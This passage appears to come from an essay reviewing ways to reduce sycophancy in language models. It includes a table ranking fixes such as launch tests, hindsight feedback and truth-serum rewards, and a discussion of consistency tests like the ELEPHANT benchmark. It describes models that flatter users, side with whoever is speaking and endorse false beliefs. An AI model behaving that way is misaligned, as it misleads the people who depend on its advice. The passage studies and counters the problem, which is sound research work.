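The tests can still miss harm to a small group, as standard sycophancy tests did when Williams and colleagues trained models with users of whom 2% were susceptible. A launch test should therefore include long conversations with users who seem dependent or easily persuaded. A test also makes a model safer only if the company is willing to delay a release that users like.

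### Ranking the fixes by evidence

No experiment compares all these fixes on the same model, so any ranking involves some judgement. The table lists them from the strongest evidence to the weakest.

| Fix | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy tests before launch | Found errors in all five warm models that standard tests mostly missed | Detects the problem but doesn't correct it |
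| Hindsight feedback | Higher utility and less regret among 200 people | Simple shopping decisions with simulated outcomes |
| Penalties and truth-serum rewards | Less sycophancy about poems and true/false questions | No evidence about open-ended advice |
| Training examples with a suitable tone | Some improvement in three small models | Sycophancy stayed above 90%, and other skills sometimes suffered |
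| Separate ratings | Better judgements by language models | No significant improvement among crowdworkers |
| Style control | Large changes in model rankings | Can remove real help and miss calm flattery |
| Reweighting data or changing raters | Large differences between existing datasets | Nobody trained a model to test it |
| Rewarding warmth only in correct answers | Sound reasoning | No direct test |

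I put launch tests first because they can catch a failure whatever its cause, including one introduced by another fix. Hindsight feedback has the best evidence of improving what people actually get, but I would be surprised if the effect were as large for complicated decisions.

### When nobody knows the right answer

Several of these fixes can't be used for personal advice. Correctness ratings, conditional rewards and penalties for endorsing false beliefs all need someone to specify the right answer. The truth-serum reward doesn't, but it needs a short list of possible answers and can only bring out the model's own view. Style control also works without a right answer, but without one it can't distinguish comfort from flattery.

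Consistency tests are more useful here. The ELEPHANT benchmark includes 1,591 pairs of posts in which each side describes the same conflict. A model that tells both people they did nothing wrong is probably siding with whoever is speaking. The poem test similarly checks whether the model's opinion follows the user's, which doesn't require knowing how good the poem is. A developer could have the baker describe her secret spending in one conversation and her husband describe it in another, then compare the replies.

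These tests are limited because sometimes neither person is at fault, and because a model could pass by blaming everyone. They should therefore be used alongside a check that the reply considers the absent person's point of view. The affirming model in Cheng and colleagues' live chats rarely did this.

Delayed ratings can also help, because people can often say a month later whether they are glad they apologised, even if no expert could have predicted it. But the baker's delayed rating would still give only her view. To find out how the advice affected her marriage, someone would have to ask her husband as well.
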